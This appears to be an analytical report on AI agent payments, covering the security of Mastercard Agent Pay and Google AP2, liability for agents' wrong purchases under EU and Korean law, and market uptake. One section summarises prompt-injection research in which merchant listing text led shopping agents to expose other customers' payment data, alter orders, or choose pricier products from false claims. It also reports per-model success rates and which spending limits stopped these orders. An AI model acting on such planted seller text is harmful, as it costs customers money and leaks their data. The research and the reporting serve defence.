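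The Korean payments support even less, because neither company said when the customer gave approval.

### How a seller's words can change an agent's choice

The mistakes described so far are accidental. Prompt injection is more worrying because someone else causes the mistake deliberately. An agent has to read product descriptions to shop, and a seller can put instructions to the agent in them.

*Whispers of Wealth* (2026), by Debi and colleagues, seems to have been the first published test of such attacks on Google's AP2 protocol. They argue that AP2's signatures protect the execution of a purchase but not the reasoning that leads to it. Their attacks on the first version of AP2 changed how an agent ranked products and made it reveal a user's data. The test covered ten attempts at one task, buying basketball shoes, on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, so it showed that the attacks were possible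 but not how often they would work.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger set of tests on AP2 version 0.2, published in September. They installed Google's sample shopping system without changing its code, connected it to different AI models, and added a dishonest merchant. The merchant could write whatever it liked in its own listings but had no access to the model, the customer's instructions or the customer's wallet. All the customers and cards were fictional. They tried three kinds of attack:

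1. Text in a listing told the agent to look up another customer's payment methods. This worked in 90% of 50 attempts.
2. Text told the agent to change the order, for example by adding an item or raising a price. This worked in 56% of 50 attempts.
3. Text gave the agent no instruction but made a factual claim that favoured the more expensive of two suitable products. This worked in 73.3% of 90 attempts.

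The first two results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the default model in Google's sample agents, and the third is for its successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The success rates are high partly because Louck and colleagues kept improving the wording of the attacks. In the first round, the first attack succeeded only 32% of the time and the second only 14%. The final figures therefore show what a persistent attacker could achieve, and an ordinary exaggerated product description would probably succeed less often.

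The third attack matters most for the customer's wishes. AI companies train models to ignore instructions in web pages, but this attack contains none. The agent reads a plausible claim, reasons sensibly from it and recommends the wrong product. The resulting order is for a real product at its advertised price. Louck and colleagues ran 68 of these manipulated orders through checks that compare an order with the shop's listing, and all of them passed.

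How often the third attack worked varied widely between models:

| Model | Company | Share of completed replies in which the attack worked |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) | Google | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 61.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Google | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 41.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Google | 23.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1.2% |

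The table shows some of the 17 Google models tested, which all fell between 23.3% and 73.3%. Newer or more expensive models weren't reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did three times as badly as the model it replaced, and the Pro models did worse than some of the cheap ones. Claude Opus 5 usually declined to recommend the unfamiliar expensive brand, checked the claim with the merchant or suggested a third product. So a model can treat a seller's claim as something to verify, and Louck and colleagues conclude that companies can probably train models to do so.

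A further test covered 27 models from six organisations. They acted on the factual claim in 71.8% of attempts. The results ranged from all 32 attempts for the preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro to one for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and none for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed an outright instruction in 7 of 90 attempts but acted on a factual claim in 9 of 32. The two sets of tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that claims get past defences built to stop commands.

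Google's consumer assistant was also vulnerable. When Louck and colleagues pasted the seller's sentence into the chat, the assistant rejected it all eight times. When it read the same sentence on a web page, it recommended the more expensive product in all 12 attempts. The same page without the sentence never changed its recommendation. The assistant's filter seems to be much stricter about what the user types than about what the assistant finds for itself, but shopping requires the opposite. On the premium version, the attack worked in 11 of 13 attempts. In one of the two failures, the model identified the sentence as attempted prompt injection.

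These experiments used fictional merchants, and the third attack changed a recommendation without completing a payment. A customer who had to approve the order could still have refused it, but the agent might well have given them the same false claim as the reason for spending more. Approval at purchase protects well against the wrong shoe size, which the customer can see, but less well against a false claim that the cheaper product is no longer available, which the customer would have to check independently.

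Nobody in these tests attacked Mastercard Agent Pay. Its agents face the same basic problem whenever they read a seller's text. The payments in Romania and South Korea probably didn't expose them to it, because the sellers took part in the projects.

### What the designers expect the limits to do

Google's documentation for AP2 assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every AI agent as a potential attacker. The designers rely on the customer's signed limits to restrict the damage. A manipulated agent may choose badly, but it can't pay an unapproved merchant or spend more than the customer allowed.

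Louck and colleagues tested this answer on manipulated orders from the 27 models. They used the two limits that one of Google's sample agents sets: a list of allowed payees and a maximum amount. The payee list blocked all 634 attempts to send the money to someone else. A maximum equal to the price the customer had asked for blocked all 534 inflated prices. But all 597 orders with an unrequested extra item passed, because the extra didn't raise the total. A list of acceptable products should have stopped these orders under AP2's matching rule, but the sample agent didn't set one.

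A tight maximum also blocked all 567 orders in which the agent had switched to a more expensive product, but a generous one can let such orders through. Suppose a suitable racket and balls cost 180 dollars, and a seller persuades the agent to buy a different racket that brings the total to 280. The order fails with a limit of 200 dollars but passes with the limit of 300 in Mastercard's example. A limit caps the loss, as Google's designers intended, but this one still lets a seller raise the total by up to 120 dollars.

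Google's other sample agent, for purchases where the customer is present, sets no limits, so any order passes the software's limit check. This is reasonable if the customer examines the final order, but a developer who adapted the code for unattended purchases would have to remember to add limits.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. They listed 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one of the five ways a company might set up the system. No complete public AP2 service was available in August, so they built their own and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. They assumed that attackers couldn't forge a signature. The main weakness was the unsigned material that an agent reads before signing, such as catalogues and messages from other agents. An attacker who controls that material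 can get a valid signature on an order the customer didn't want.

Louck and colleagues classify Verifiable Intent as a record that can be used after a purchase but can't prevent one. This seems too harsh, since software in Mastercard's design checks the amount, payee and merchant before the payment goes through. But if the customer has set only a budget and a shop, these checks can't stop the agent from buying the wrong product. Pico similarly argues that a valid chain of permission doesn't show whether the agent is good at shopping. According to Pico, the specification leaves a place for evidence of an agent's past behaviour but doesn't define what that evidence should be. Pico's company sells a product meant to fill this gap, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the gap.

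### Asking the customer before spending more

Since the signed order looks normal, Louck and colleagues propose checking the price. Their software finds the cheapest product that meets the customer's stated requirements and asks for confirmation if the agent has chosen a more expensive one. It flagged all 68 manipulated orders, but it also interrupted all 16 legitimate purchases in which the more expensive product was the right choice and the customer hadn't given a budget. It didn't interrupt any of the eight legitimate purchases in which the customer had given one.

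They present a stated budget as a way to avoid these interruptions without losing protection, which is doubtful for the tennis example. If a budget of 300 dollars counts as permission to spend 300 dollars, the software would let the 280-dollar order through without a question, whether the agent chose it for good reasons or because a seller misled it. The customer would need to set a budget close to the real price, but finding that price is part of the agent's job. The method also can't catch a seller who promotes a bad product at the lowest price, and it depends on customers reading the question before they tap "yes".

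A better model would help with all of these cases. Louck and colleagues argue that a payment company can't rely on this, because partners choose their own models and neither a model's brand nor its price predicts how well it resists. But the company could test the models. Running the 1,440 core scenarios of their benchmark on eight models cost Louck and colleagues $7.35. Mastercard already certifies agents before they can use Agent Pay, so it could require such a test, although its published requirements don't include one.

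Louck and colleagues reported the first attack, which exposed another customer's payment methods, to Google's security reward programme. Google accepted it as a bug of moderate severity and assigned an engineer, but the attack still worked on the current sample system when the researchers published. They reported the attacks based on factual claims separately, and Google was still reviewing those.

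## Who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing

Suppose an agent spends 150 euros at an online shoe shop with a Romanian customer's Mastercard, and the customer wants the money back. A thief may have broken into the customer's account with the agent's operator and ordered the shoes. The agent may have exceeded the customer's limit of 120 euros. It may have stayed within a limit of 200 euros but bought a toddler's size 24. Or it may have bought the right shoes from a shop that never sent them.

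Existing rules deal fairly well with theft and missing parcels, because both problems are much older than AI agents. Nobody has settled who pays when an agent overspends. If it buys the wrong item, such as the wrong shoes for a toddler, the customer probably bears the loss unless the shop accepts a return.

### Refunds and chargebacks

The customer would normally complain to the issuer. The law determines whether the issuer must refund the customer, and the card network's rules determine whether the issuer can recover the money through a chargeback. A chargeback takes the money from the acquirer, which usually takes it from the shop in turn.

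The main EU law is the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015). Romania applies it through Law 209/2019, which can depart from it on only a few points. The EU plans to replace most of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation, which would apply directly in every member state. The European Parliament's *Proposal for a Regulation on payment services in the internal market* (2024) contains a committee's version of the text, and Parliament and the member states reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. PSD2 was still in force in September 2026, so it governed BCR's purchase in April.

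Under PSD2, a customer must report an unauthorised payment without undue delay and within 13 months. *Chargeback reason codes*, a guide from the acquirer Elavon, gives 120 days for a Mastercard dispute over a payment the cardholder didn't authorise. So if the customer first notices the payment after six months, the issuer may have to refund it after the deadline for charging it back to the shop has passed.

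| What went wrong | Customer's rights under EU law | Chargeback | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief used the agent | Refund from the issuer, sometimes minus up to 50 euros | Fraud | The issuer if the payment was properly authenticated, otherwise often the shop |
| The agent spent 150 euros against a limit of 120 | Refund if the customer didn't consent to 150 euros | Unclear | Unsettled |
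| The agent bought the wrong size within its limit | No refund from the issuer, but usually 14 days to return the shoes | Weak case, because the shop sent what the agent ordered | The customer, if the shop won't take a return |
| The shop didn't deliver | Refund from the shop | Goods not provided | The shop, or its acquirer if the shop can't pay |

### A thief uses the agent

Under PSD2, a payment counts as authorised only if the payer consented to it (Better Regulation, *Article 64 Consent and withdrawal of consent*). The customer never agreed to the thief's purchase, so the issuer must refund the 150 euros by the end of the next business day. It can delay the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and reports them to the authorities in writing.

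The customer may have to bear up to 50 euros of the loss if someone stole or misused the card or its credentials. The customer pays nothing if the theft was impossible to notice before the payment, or if the issuer didn't require strong customer authentication. But a customer who was grossly negligent with a PIN or other security credentials can lose the full 150 euros.

The issuer has to prove such negligence. Under the European Union directive, a record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to show the customer authorised the payment. A passkey signature is stronger evidence, because a thief would have needed the customer's device and a way to unlock it. But someone may have watched the customer enter the PIN and then taken the phone.

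What counts as gross negligence is less clear when a customer uses an agent. The customer might leave the agent logged in on a shared computer, or type card details into an uncertified agent that stores them insecurely. PSD2 requires customers to take "all reasonable steps" to keep their credentials safe, but this rule was meant for cases such as writing a PIN on a piece of paper. Courts will have to decide which steps are reasonable for someone who lets software shop for them.

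After refunding the customer, the issuer may try to recover the money from the shop. This is routine, as Mastercard's dispute code for missing cardholder authorisation made up about 41% of the Mastercard chargebacks in Elavon's 2024 figures. Whether the issuer succeeds depends largely on authentication. Reshmi Suresh, head of agent payments at the payment processor Worldpay, writes in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the issuer generally carries the fraud risk when an agent authenticates properly and pays with a correctly issued token, as it does for other authenticated token payments.

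According to *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the shop ultimately bears the loss unless it can show that the transaction was properly authorised and authenticated. This makes Mastercard's advice to skip 3-D Secure for recognised agents a little uncomfortable for shops, because their evidence is then a passkey check that someone else ran.

### The agent spends more than the customer allowed

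Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy shoes and lets it pay, with a limit of 120 euros, and the agent spends 150. Whether the customer's consent legally covers that payment probably depends on where the customer set the limit.

PSD2 lets a customer and an issuer agree on spending limits for a card. If the 120 euros was such a limit, the issuer should have declined the payment. If the issuer approved it by mistake, the customer has a strong claim that the payment was unauthorised. The customer might recover the full 150 euros, since the 50-euro deduction applies to lost, stolen or misappropriated cards and credentials, and an agent's overspending does not obviously involve any of these.

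The claim is much weaker if the customer mentioned the limit only in a chat with the agent. Under PSD2, customers give consent in the form they have agreed with their payment provider. The issuer could argue that it received a valid token and passkey signature, which its terms treat as consent, and that it never saw the chat. The customer would then have to raise the claim with the agent's operator.

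If the customer looked at an order for 150 euros and confirmed it with a fingerprint, the earlier limit hardly matters, because the customer approved the higher price, perhaps without noticing it.

Another PSD2 refund rule might help. It covers authorised payments started "by or through" the shop when the customer didn't approve an exact amount and the final amount was more than the customer could reasonably have expected. The customer has eight weeks to ask for the full amount back, and the issuer then has ten business days to pay or explain its refusal. The rule suits cases such as a hotel charging for unexpected extras after checkout. A customer who set a limit of 120 euros could argue that a 150-euro charge was unexpected, but the issuer could reply that the customer's own agent started the payment. The rule is also of little use to someone whose agent spent 190 euros of a 200-euro budget,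 because the budget suggests the customer expected to pay up to that much.

Even when the customer gets a refund, someone else has to bear the loss. A signed Verifiable Intent record could help show who was at fault. If it contained a limit of 120 euros and the shop accepted 150, the shop ignored a limit it could have checked. If the agent had recorded the limit as 200 by mistake, the shop did nothing wrong and the agent's operator looks responsible. But the record is only evidence and doesn't oblige the operator to pay. The law firm Ashurst considers it unclear who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate or misreads its instructions, and advises companies to address liability in their contracts.

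Mastercard has not settled who bears the loss. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that a *Fortune* reporter asked the company who would be responsible for an agent's incorrect, fraudulent or unauthorised purchase. Mastercard pointed to Verifiable Intent but did not specify who would ultimately be responsible if an agent bought something outside its instructions. The question had just become more practical because, on 17 September, Mastercard had introduced a way to give an agent a virtual card and let it buy without asking before each purchase.

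### The agent keeps to its limit but buys the wrong shoes

The toddler's shoes cost less than the limit and came from a permitted shop, so the payment was authorised. PSD2 doesn't entitle the customer to a refund from the issuer for an authorised payment just because the purchase was a bad one. The customer generally can't cancel the payment once the issuer has received the payment order.

A chargeback is also unlikely to succeed. Mastercard's *Chargeback Guide* (2022) has a category for goods that were defective or not as described, but the shop correctly described the shoes as size 24 and sent size 24. The misunderstanding was between the customer and the agent. Suresh expects merchants to win many of these disputes, but fighting each one costs them money.

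For shoes, the best remedy comes from EU consumer law rather than payment law. Customers usually have 14 days to withdraw from an online purchase without giving a reason, so they can return the shoes and may lose only the postage. If the shop accepts the return but doesn't pay the refund, the customer can use another dispute category, "Credit Not Processed", in Mastercard's *Chargeback Guide Merchant Edition* (2023).

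This right doesn't cover passenger transport, or hotel rooms, catering and leisure activities booked for a specific date. Most of the purchases in the demonstrations were of these types, such as concert tickets, a coffee tasting, a ski trip and airport rides, and they are among the hardest to undo. A customer in Romania whose agent books a 150-euro wine tasting on the wrong Saturday could lose the whole amount unless the seller's cancellation policy allows a refund.

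*Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* (Wagman, 2026) gives a more expensive example. An agent with a budget of 5,000 dollars books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts an offer from the airline's agent that quietly removes checked bags. The customer authorised every payment, and every seller delivered what the agent ordered. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School whose company works on AI, lists five parties that might bear the loss: the customer who gave a vague instruction, the company whose model misread it, the merchant whose agent obtained worse terms, the platform that ranked the options, and the payment provider.

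Payment executives have been equally unsure. In TSG's *Agentic AI Raises Liability Issues*, Mike Lozanoff, JPMorgan Chase's head of merchant services, asked whether an agent might hallucinate and buy something nobody had requested, and said it wasn't clear who would have to fix that. Robert Kraal, co-founder of the payment processor Silverflow, told Payment Expert (2026) that the technology was mostly in place but liability was still unclear in most cases where something goes wrong.

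Whether the customer can sue the agent's operator depends mostly on the contract between them, and the operator is likely to exclude as much liability as the law allows. New EU product liability rules treat software as a product from 9 December 2026, but they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not wasted money. In the United States, lawyers look to the law of agency, which generally binds people to what their human agents do with their authority. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in October 2025 that courts had not yet applied those principles to autonomous AI systems.

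Louck and colleagues showed that a seller's false claim in a product listing can make an agent recommend a more expensive product. The resulting payment is within the limit and looks normal, so the issuer would probably treat it as authorised. The customer would have a better case against the seller for misleading advertising, but would first have to discover that the agent had read a false claim.

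### The shop never sends the shoes

The simplest failure is a shop that never delivers. Mastercard's guide has a dispute category for goods or services that the merchant did not provide, and it applies regardless of who placed the order. The issuer returns the 150 euros and recovers it from the acquirer, which takes it from the shop. If the shop has gone bankrupt or was fake from the start, the acquirer may be unable to collect and have to absorb the loss.

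PSD2 adds little protection, because the customer authorised the payment. The customer can claim a refund from the shop under consumer law, but that is slow and may be worthless if the shop has disappeared. In this case, the network's private rules protect the customer better than payment law does.

If the agent typed the wrong street number, though, the shop may have a courier's record showing that it delivered the order as instructed. The dispute would then more closely resemble the one over the toddler's shoes, because the shop correctly carried out a mistaken order.

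### Why EU law favours approval at purchase

Under PSD2, strong customer authentication for an online payment must "dynamically link the transaction to a specific amount and a specific payee". This is straightforward when the customer approves the order at the time of purchase, because the shop and price are already set.

When a customer sets limits in advance, their approval can't be linked to a specific amount and payee. For example, a customer uses a fingerprint on Monday to approve a budget of 200 euros for shoes. On Thursday, the agent finds a pair for 150 euros at a shop the customer has never heard of. The price and the shop weren't known when the customer approved the budget, and the customer isn't there to approve them on Thursday.

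PSD2's rule on consent is more flexible, since it lets a customer consent to a series of payments. A customer could validly agree to let an agent buy things for a month, but the issuer would still have to authenticate each payment separately. This is probably why Suresh wrote that the European rules, as written, can prevent an agent's transaction from completing.

None of the ways around the problem suits an agent that is free to choose the shop. One is to treat the purchase like a subscription, where the customer authenticates once, when setting up the arrangement, and the shop starts the later payments. Ashurst notes that authentication is still necessary when an agent sets up such an arrangement. The subscription approach works if the customer already knows the shop, as with a weekly grocery order.

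EU technical rules let payment companies with low fraud rates skip strong customer authentication for some low-risk payments, and a 150-euro payment can fall within the limit. But if the issuer doesn't require authentication, the customer bears none of the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted fraudulently. The issuer or acquirer that skips the check takes on more of the risk, so it has good reason to be careful with agents it doesn't know well.

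The rule makes agents less convenient. A lawyer named Tilbury told Pinsent Masons, another law firm, that if an agent sought confirmation for every small action, using it would essentially be like ordinary manual checkout. That is true of many small purchases, but for a 150-euro pair of shoes, confirming with a fingerprint is worth the effort because the buyer might spot the wrong size.

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which drafts the technical rules on authentication, has said little that resolves this. In a November 2025 factsheet on the EU's AI Act, it found no significant contradictions with banking and payments law and no immediate need for new guidelines, according to Regulation Tomorrow. The factsheet covers the AI Act in general, so it doesn't settle whether an agent may pay from a budget. A question submitted to the EBA about open banking is more relevant. The questioner argued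 that long-lived tokens linked to a customer, rather than to a particular payment order, could undermine strong customer authentication. That objection would also apply to an agent's standing permission, but it is the questioner's view and not an EBA ruling.

### South Korea: card law and a promise of compensation

South Korean law also protects customers mainly against thieves and technical failures. Under the Specialized Credit Finance Business Act, a card company generally bears losses from a lost or stolen card if they occur after the customer reports it or up to 60 days before. It also bears losses from forged cards and from card details stolen by hacking. Customers may have to pay if they acted intentionally or with gross negligence. If a thief used Shinhan's agent to spend 250,000 won (roughly 150 euros), Shinhan would therefore probably have to bear most or all of the loss.

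The Electronic Financial Transactions Act requires a financial company to investigate an error in an electronic payment when a customer asks, and to report the result within two weeks. An error means that a transaction was not carried out according to the contract or the customer's instruction, through no fault of the customer. The instruction here is the one the customer gives to the financial company. If the agent misunderstands the customer and then sends Shinhan a clear order to pay, Shinhan has followed the instruction it received, even though the agent bought the wrong thing.

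This distinction would be harder to maintain if the card company helped run the agent. Shinhan and Hana Card plan to let customers pay inside SK Telecom's chat window, where a customer may reasonably think the request and the payment are part of one service. It is unclear whether a court would agree.

Korean online shoppers who buy the wrong thing usually have seven days to withdraw from the purchase. If an item costing 200,000 won or more isn't delivered, a customer paying for it by card in at least three instalments can refuse to pay the rest. This right doesn't apply if the customer paid all at once.

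Shinhan and Hana have promised more than these laws seem to require. According to Financial News, they plan to offer compensation and dispute-resolution procedures for system errors and agents' mistaken purchases. The rules on theft leave the loss from a mistaken purchase with the customer. But the companies haven't published a maximum payout, a deadline or a definition of a mistake. They haven't said who would decide whether the agent misunderstood a clear request or the customer made a vague one. Customers can't use the procedures yet, because the payment service hasn't launched.

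### What the companies offer

Mastercard tells merchants that ordinary chargeback rights and dispute procedures apply to agent payments. It told *Fortune* that customers will have the same protections they already have when they pay by card. Those protections help with theft and missing parcels, but not when an agent buys a toddler's shoes in the wrong size, because they don't cover ordering the wrong size.

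In *Inside agentic commerce*, Mastercard executives Reiskind, McWaters and Vale (2026) imagined a customer who asks for blue pants and receives blue underwear because the agent used the British meaning of "pants". They asked whether the retailer, the agent's developer or the customer should pay, but answered only that Mastercard and its partners were working on standards.

Worldpay says "no liability shift exists yet", meaning no network rule that moves this type of loss from one party to another. Suresh warns that without a signed record of what the customer authorised, the outcome of a dispute is hard to predict, and issuers tend to side with the cardholder. A dishonest customer could also keep the goods and blame the agent. Worldpay is paid by merchants and openly lobbies for them, so it has a reason to stress these risks, but they follow fairly directly from how chargebacks work.

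American Express has gone furthest. On 14 April 2026 it announced Amex Agent Purchase Protection, which it calls the industry's first commitment to protect customers from errors by registered agents. The terms in American Express' *The next generation of commerce* are fairly narrow:

- The customer needs a US credit card that American Express itself issued.
- The agent must be registered with American Express and use its developer kit.
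- The agent must have sent American Express a statement of what the customer wanted, which the customer has authenticated.
- The purchase must differ from that statement.
- The customer must first try to return the goods, where possible.

If a claim succeeds, American Express covers the full price and other reasonable charges that the error caused. A US customer who authenticated a request for size 42 and received size 24 should have a good claim. An agent's judgement is most useful when a request is subjective or impossible to verify, such as one for the "best" running shoes, but American Express may refuse claims over such requests.

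American Express can make this promise more easily than Mastercard because it often acts as issuer, network and acquirer at once, so it doesn't have to persuade thousands of separate banks to accept a new cost. The cover protects the cardholder, but as Suresh points out, it doesn't settle how much of the loss the merchant absorbs.

The promise was also for "the future". Mastercard's guide for merchants says American Express's system already includes the cover, which goes further than American Express's own terms. The first service to use the developer kit was ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises to preserve existing card protections "for eligible disputes". *ChatGPT Wallet rolls out to more American Express cardholders* (Apetrei, 2026) also reports that purchases keep the card's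 usual protections, but does not mention the cover for agent error.

That cover might make little difference in ChatGPT Wallet, because customers check the final basket and confirm every purchase. If American Express treats the confirmed basket as the customer's intent, an item in the wrong size matches that intent even if the customer overlooked the mistake. The cover would be much more useful when customers set limits in advance and don't see the order before the agent pays.

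Wagman proposes assigning the loss in advance to the party that could prevent it at the lowest cost. For the toddler's shoes, this is probably the agent's operator, which chose the model, can test it on thousands of orders, and could have the agent ask about an unusual size. The customer could easily prevent the error only if the agent showed the order first, and the issuer never sees the size. For overspending, the network might be the better choice, because it can decline a payment above a limit it holds.

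Getting anyone to accept such a rule is difficult. Wagman argues that the companies now writing the standards for agent payments are poorly placed to allocate losses, since each would prefer the loss to fall on someone else. Yet the card networks did allocate losses when they introduced chip cards. Whichever party had not adopted the technology bore certain losses from counterfeit cards, which gave banks and merchants a strong reason to upgrade. A similar rule for agents could make an operator pay when its agent departs from a signed instruction, but operators would first have to accept the networks' rules on losses, as banks and merchants already do.

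## From demonstration to use: availability and demand

Van de Walle wrote in June 2026 that Mastercard had enabled all its European issuers for Agent Pay, so BCR customers already have cards that can take part. But BCR hasn't announced a service they can sign up for.

Romania has reached the pilot stage. "Enabled" means only that the network and the issuer can process an agent payment with the card. A completed pilot means that a customer has made at least one such payment, usually with both the customer and the merchant chosen beforehand. A service is open to the public when any cardholder can enrol a card with an agent and buy something without an invitation.

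The agent's operator requests the token, so a BCR customer might one day get access without BCR doing anything more. A foreign company could offer its agent in Romania and let people enrol their BCR cards, but none of the Romanian announcements mentions such a company.

### What cardholders can do, by market

| Market | Stage reached | Can ordinary cardholders use it? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Issuers enabled | Yes, with an agent that supports Agent Pay |
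| Romania | Issuers enabled, BCR pilot completed | No service announced |
| Spain | Issuers enabled, Santander pilot completed | Not at the time of the pilot; Santander planned more tests |
| Portugal | Issuers enabled, live payment completed | Not at the time of the payment |
| Türkiye | Garanti BBVA demonstration completed | Promised "soon" |
| Latin America | Live payments in controlled environments | Mastercard described only tests |
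| South Korea | Live payment and Shinhan test announced | Shinhan's own service is due in 2027 |

US cardholders have the most options, although these depend more on the agent than on the card. Payment Expert (2026) reported that Mastercard had integrated Agent Pay into PayPal's wallet, giving "hundreds of millions of consumers" access. That figure measures how many people PayPal could reach, not how many have let an agent buy anything. In October, Roberts (2026) wrote in *AI agents are shopping like never before* that Agent Pay makes it easy for personal agents such as Meta's Muse to pay shops and government services, including for parking tickets. ChatGPT Wallet followed in November.

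Türkiye may be next. Mastercard said the bank Garanti BBVA would soon offer agent payments in its mobile channels, after a demonstration with the cosmetics brand Atelier Rebul. Customers would be able to use their own AI assistants. However, the technology is local and was "developed with reference to" Agent Pay's principles, so it may not be the system BCR used.

Mastercard named 17 banks and processors that had made live payments in Latin America for groceries, books, make-up and digital goods, which are more ordinary purchases than a coffee tasting or an airport ride. Mastercard said the payments showed that agents can pay "securely and at scale", although all of them took place in a controlled environment.

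Customers may be unable to pay through an AI agent even when their cards are enabled for it. In Portugal, cards were technically ready, according to The Paypers, but customers still had to wait for someone to launch a service.

### A virtual card for the agent

Mastercard launched a virtual card for AI agents on 17 September 2026. According to Sataua, cardholders can cap the agent's spending, restrict it to certain retailers, or require it to get approval before checkout. PYMNTS's *Mastercard and Alchemy Partner to Enable Everyday Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that Alchemy, which provides blockchain infrastructure for apps and AI agents, said it was Mastercard's partner on an agent payment option due that week. That option was presumably the virtual card.

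Suppose a customer gives an agent a virtual card limited to 100 euros and two shoe shops. The agent can buy a 90-euro pair from one of them while the customer is asleep. A payment for a 120-euro pair should fail, and so should any payment to a third shop. The payment for the toddler's shoes would go through unless the customer had required approval and looked at the order.

When approval is switched off, the card goes further than the European pilots and fits poorly with the EU's authentication rules. Sataua doesn't say which issuers offer the card or in which countries.

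Mercury, an American company that provides banking services to businesses, offers something similar. Its *Agent cards* describes a virtual card that works at any online shop that takes Mastercard. The business builds or runs its own agent, for example with Anthropic's Claude, and sets its spending limit. The business doesn't have to wait for merchants to support agent payments, because the shop receives what looks like a normal card payment, though the shop's bot filters may still block the agent. Because Mercury leaves the choice of agent to the business, the spending limit has to provide much of the protection that certification is meant to provide in Agent Pay.

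### Agent Pay for Machines

On 10 June, Mastercard (2026) announced Agent Pay for Machines, a service for purchases that software makes from other software in quick succession. A shopper can reasonably approve the purchase of one pair of shoes, but would not want to approve 2,000 payments of a fifth of a cent. *Mastercard launches protocol to let AI agents pay each other, send micropayments* (Weiss, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys data piecemeal from a website. Mastercard's hypothetical example is a delivery agent that pays for freight, a loading bay and temperature monitoring while the goods are in transit.

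Card payments have never suited very small sums, partly because processing can cost more than the item. Agent Pay for Machines gets around this by having the customer approve once and the sellers collect in bulk. Mastercard explains the process with a coffee shop that wants a website:

1. The agent finds suppliers of photographs, text, a domain name and hosting, and presents a plan with an estimated budget.
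2. The owner approves a spending limit and chooses how to fund it. The options include a card, a credit facility and stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar. A smart contract on a blockchain records the approval.
3. The agent pays suppliers with vouchers. A supplier can check a voucher's cryptography immediately, without waiting for the blockchain.
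4. Each supplier adds up its vouchers and submits them together for settlement, then gets paid in the currency it prefers.

Charges add up like a bar tab, so if an agent makes 2,000 data requests at a fifth of a cent each, the supplier collects a single payment of four dollars. Mastercard guarantees the supplier that payment. The owner's protection is the spending limit, which doesn't help if the photographs are bad.

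Mastercard demonstrated the service in October, in a release titled *What happens when AI agents start paying each other?* (2026). Roberts describes a video in which a granola bar maker gives an agent a budget of $400 to create and run a social media campaign. The agent decides how to divide the money among images, music, a script and advertising on TikTok or Instagram, so the business sets the spending limit in advance but doesn't choose each purchase. The video can show that the payments work together, but not whether the advertisements led to sales.

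The tool in the demonstration uses x402, an open-source protocol that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase revived. Jorn Lambert, Mastercard's chief product officer, described the protocol to Roberts as a messaging language that lets a buyer and a seller agree on a means of payment, such as a card or a stablecoin.

More than 30 companies joined as first participants and supporters, including Stripe, Cloudflare, Coinbase and payOS. Part of their role is to help Mastercard work out which uses to prioritize, so the June "launch" was more like the start of a trial than the opening of a service. Karan Katyal, who runs agent payments at the processor Adyen, said in the same release that machine-to-machine payments were "still in their early stages". On the product page, Mastercard tells interested businesses to contact their Mastercard representative.

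### Evidence on demand

| Evidence | Source and its interest | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey, September 2026 | ACI Worldwide, a payments company | US and UK consumers who buy fashion; Sataua gives no sample size | 7% would let AI buy without approval under conditions they had set |
| Forecast, around December 2025 | Visa, which sells an agent payment system | None | Millions of consumers will complete purchases with agents by the 2026 holiday season |
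| Executive's assessment, October 2026 | Mastercard, which sells Agent Pay | None | Personal agents mark "a bit of a turning point" |

The survey is the only item in the table based on shoppers' answers. More than half said they were uncomfortable letting AI buy on their behalf. The features they valued most were price-drop alerts and comparisons between retailers, each chosen by 35%, while 18% chose personalised suggestions. Respondents seem to want help finding a good price but to prefer making the purchase themselves.

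The 7% figure concerns purchases made without approval, so it doesn't measure interest in the kind of payment BCR tested. It also concerns fashion, where taste and fit matter and many people enjoy choosing. The same people might let an agent reorder washing powder or pay a parking ticket. Survey answers about a product people have never used are also a weak guide to what they will do.

Lambert bases this claim on the sudden popularity of personal agents. Lambert told Roberts that a year earlier, the industry had expected agent shopping to grow through technical protocols that take some skill to use. Products such as Muse and OpenAI's Dots don't require that skill, and Lambert now thinks the market is "rapidly getting to something that will see real adoption". Lambert is still predicting real adoption, though Roberts's headline describes agents as shopping "like never before".

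Muse can search for products and go through checkout, but Sataua reports that it asks the user for final approval of the purchase. It could therefore become very popular even if few people want to give up that approval, as the ACI survey suggests. Lambert may well be right that many more people will shop with agents.

### How many payments agents make

Mastercard does not appear to have published figures for Agent Pay payments, customers or active agents. In July, its chief financial officer wrote in *Earnings review* (Mehra, 2026) that the company was "scaling Mastercard Agent Pay through live agentic commerce transactions around the world", but did not say how many transactions there had been. The third-quarter results don't show how much money the AI shopping tools bring in either, according to *Mastercard revenue gains 14% to $9.8bn as services rise 19%* (Rijo, 2026).

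The missing figures don't show that usage is negligible. Mastercard's network handled 49.3 billion transactions between July and September. A million agent payments in that quarter would have been far more than in the pilots, but only about 0.002% of the total. A company has little reason to report a share that small and a strong reason to report an impressive one, so agent payments are probably still a very small part of Mastercard's business.

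Visa's forecast of millions of users is for this season. No one can check it unless Visa publishes the number of users and says whether that includes people who asked an agent for advice but paid for the goods themselves.

### Why the card networks are building it anyway

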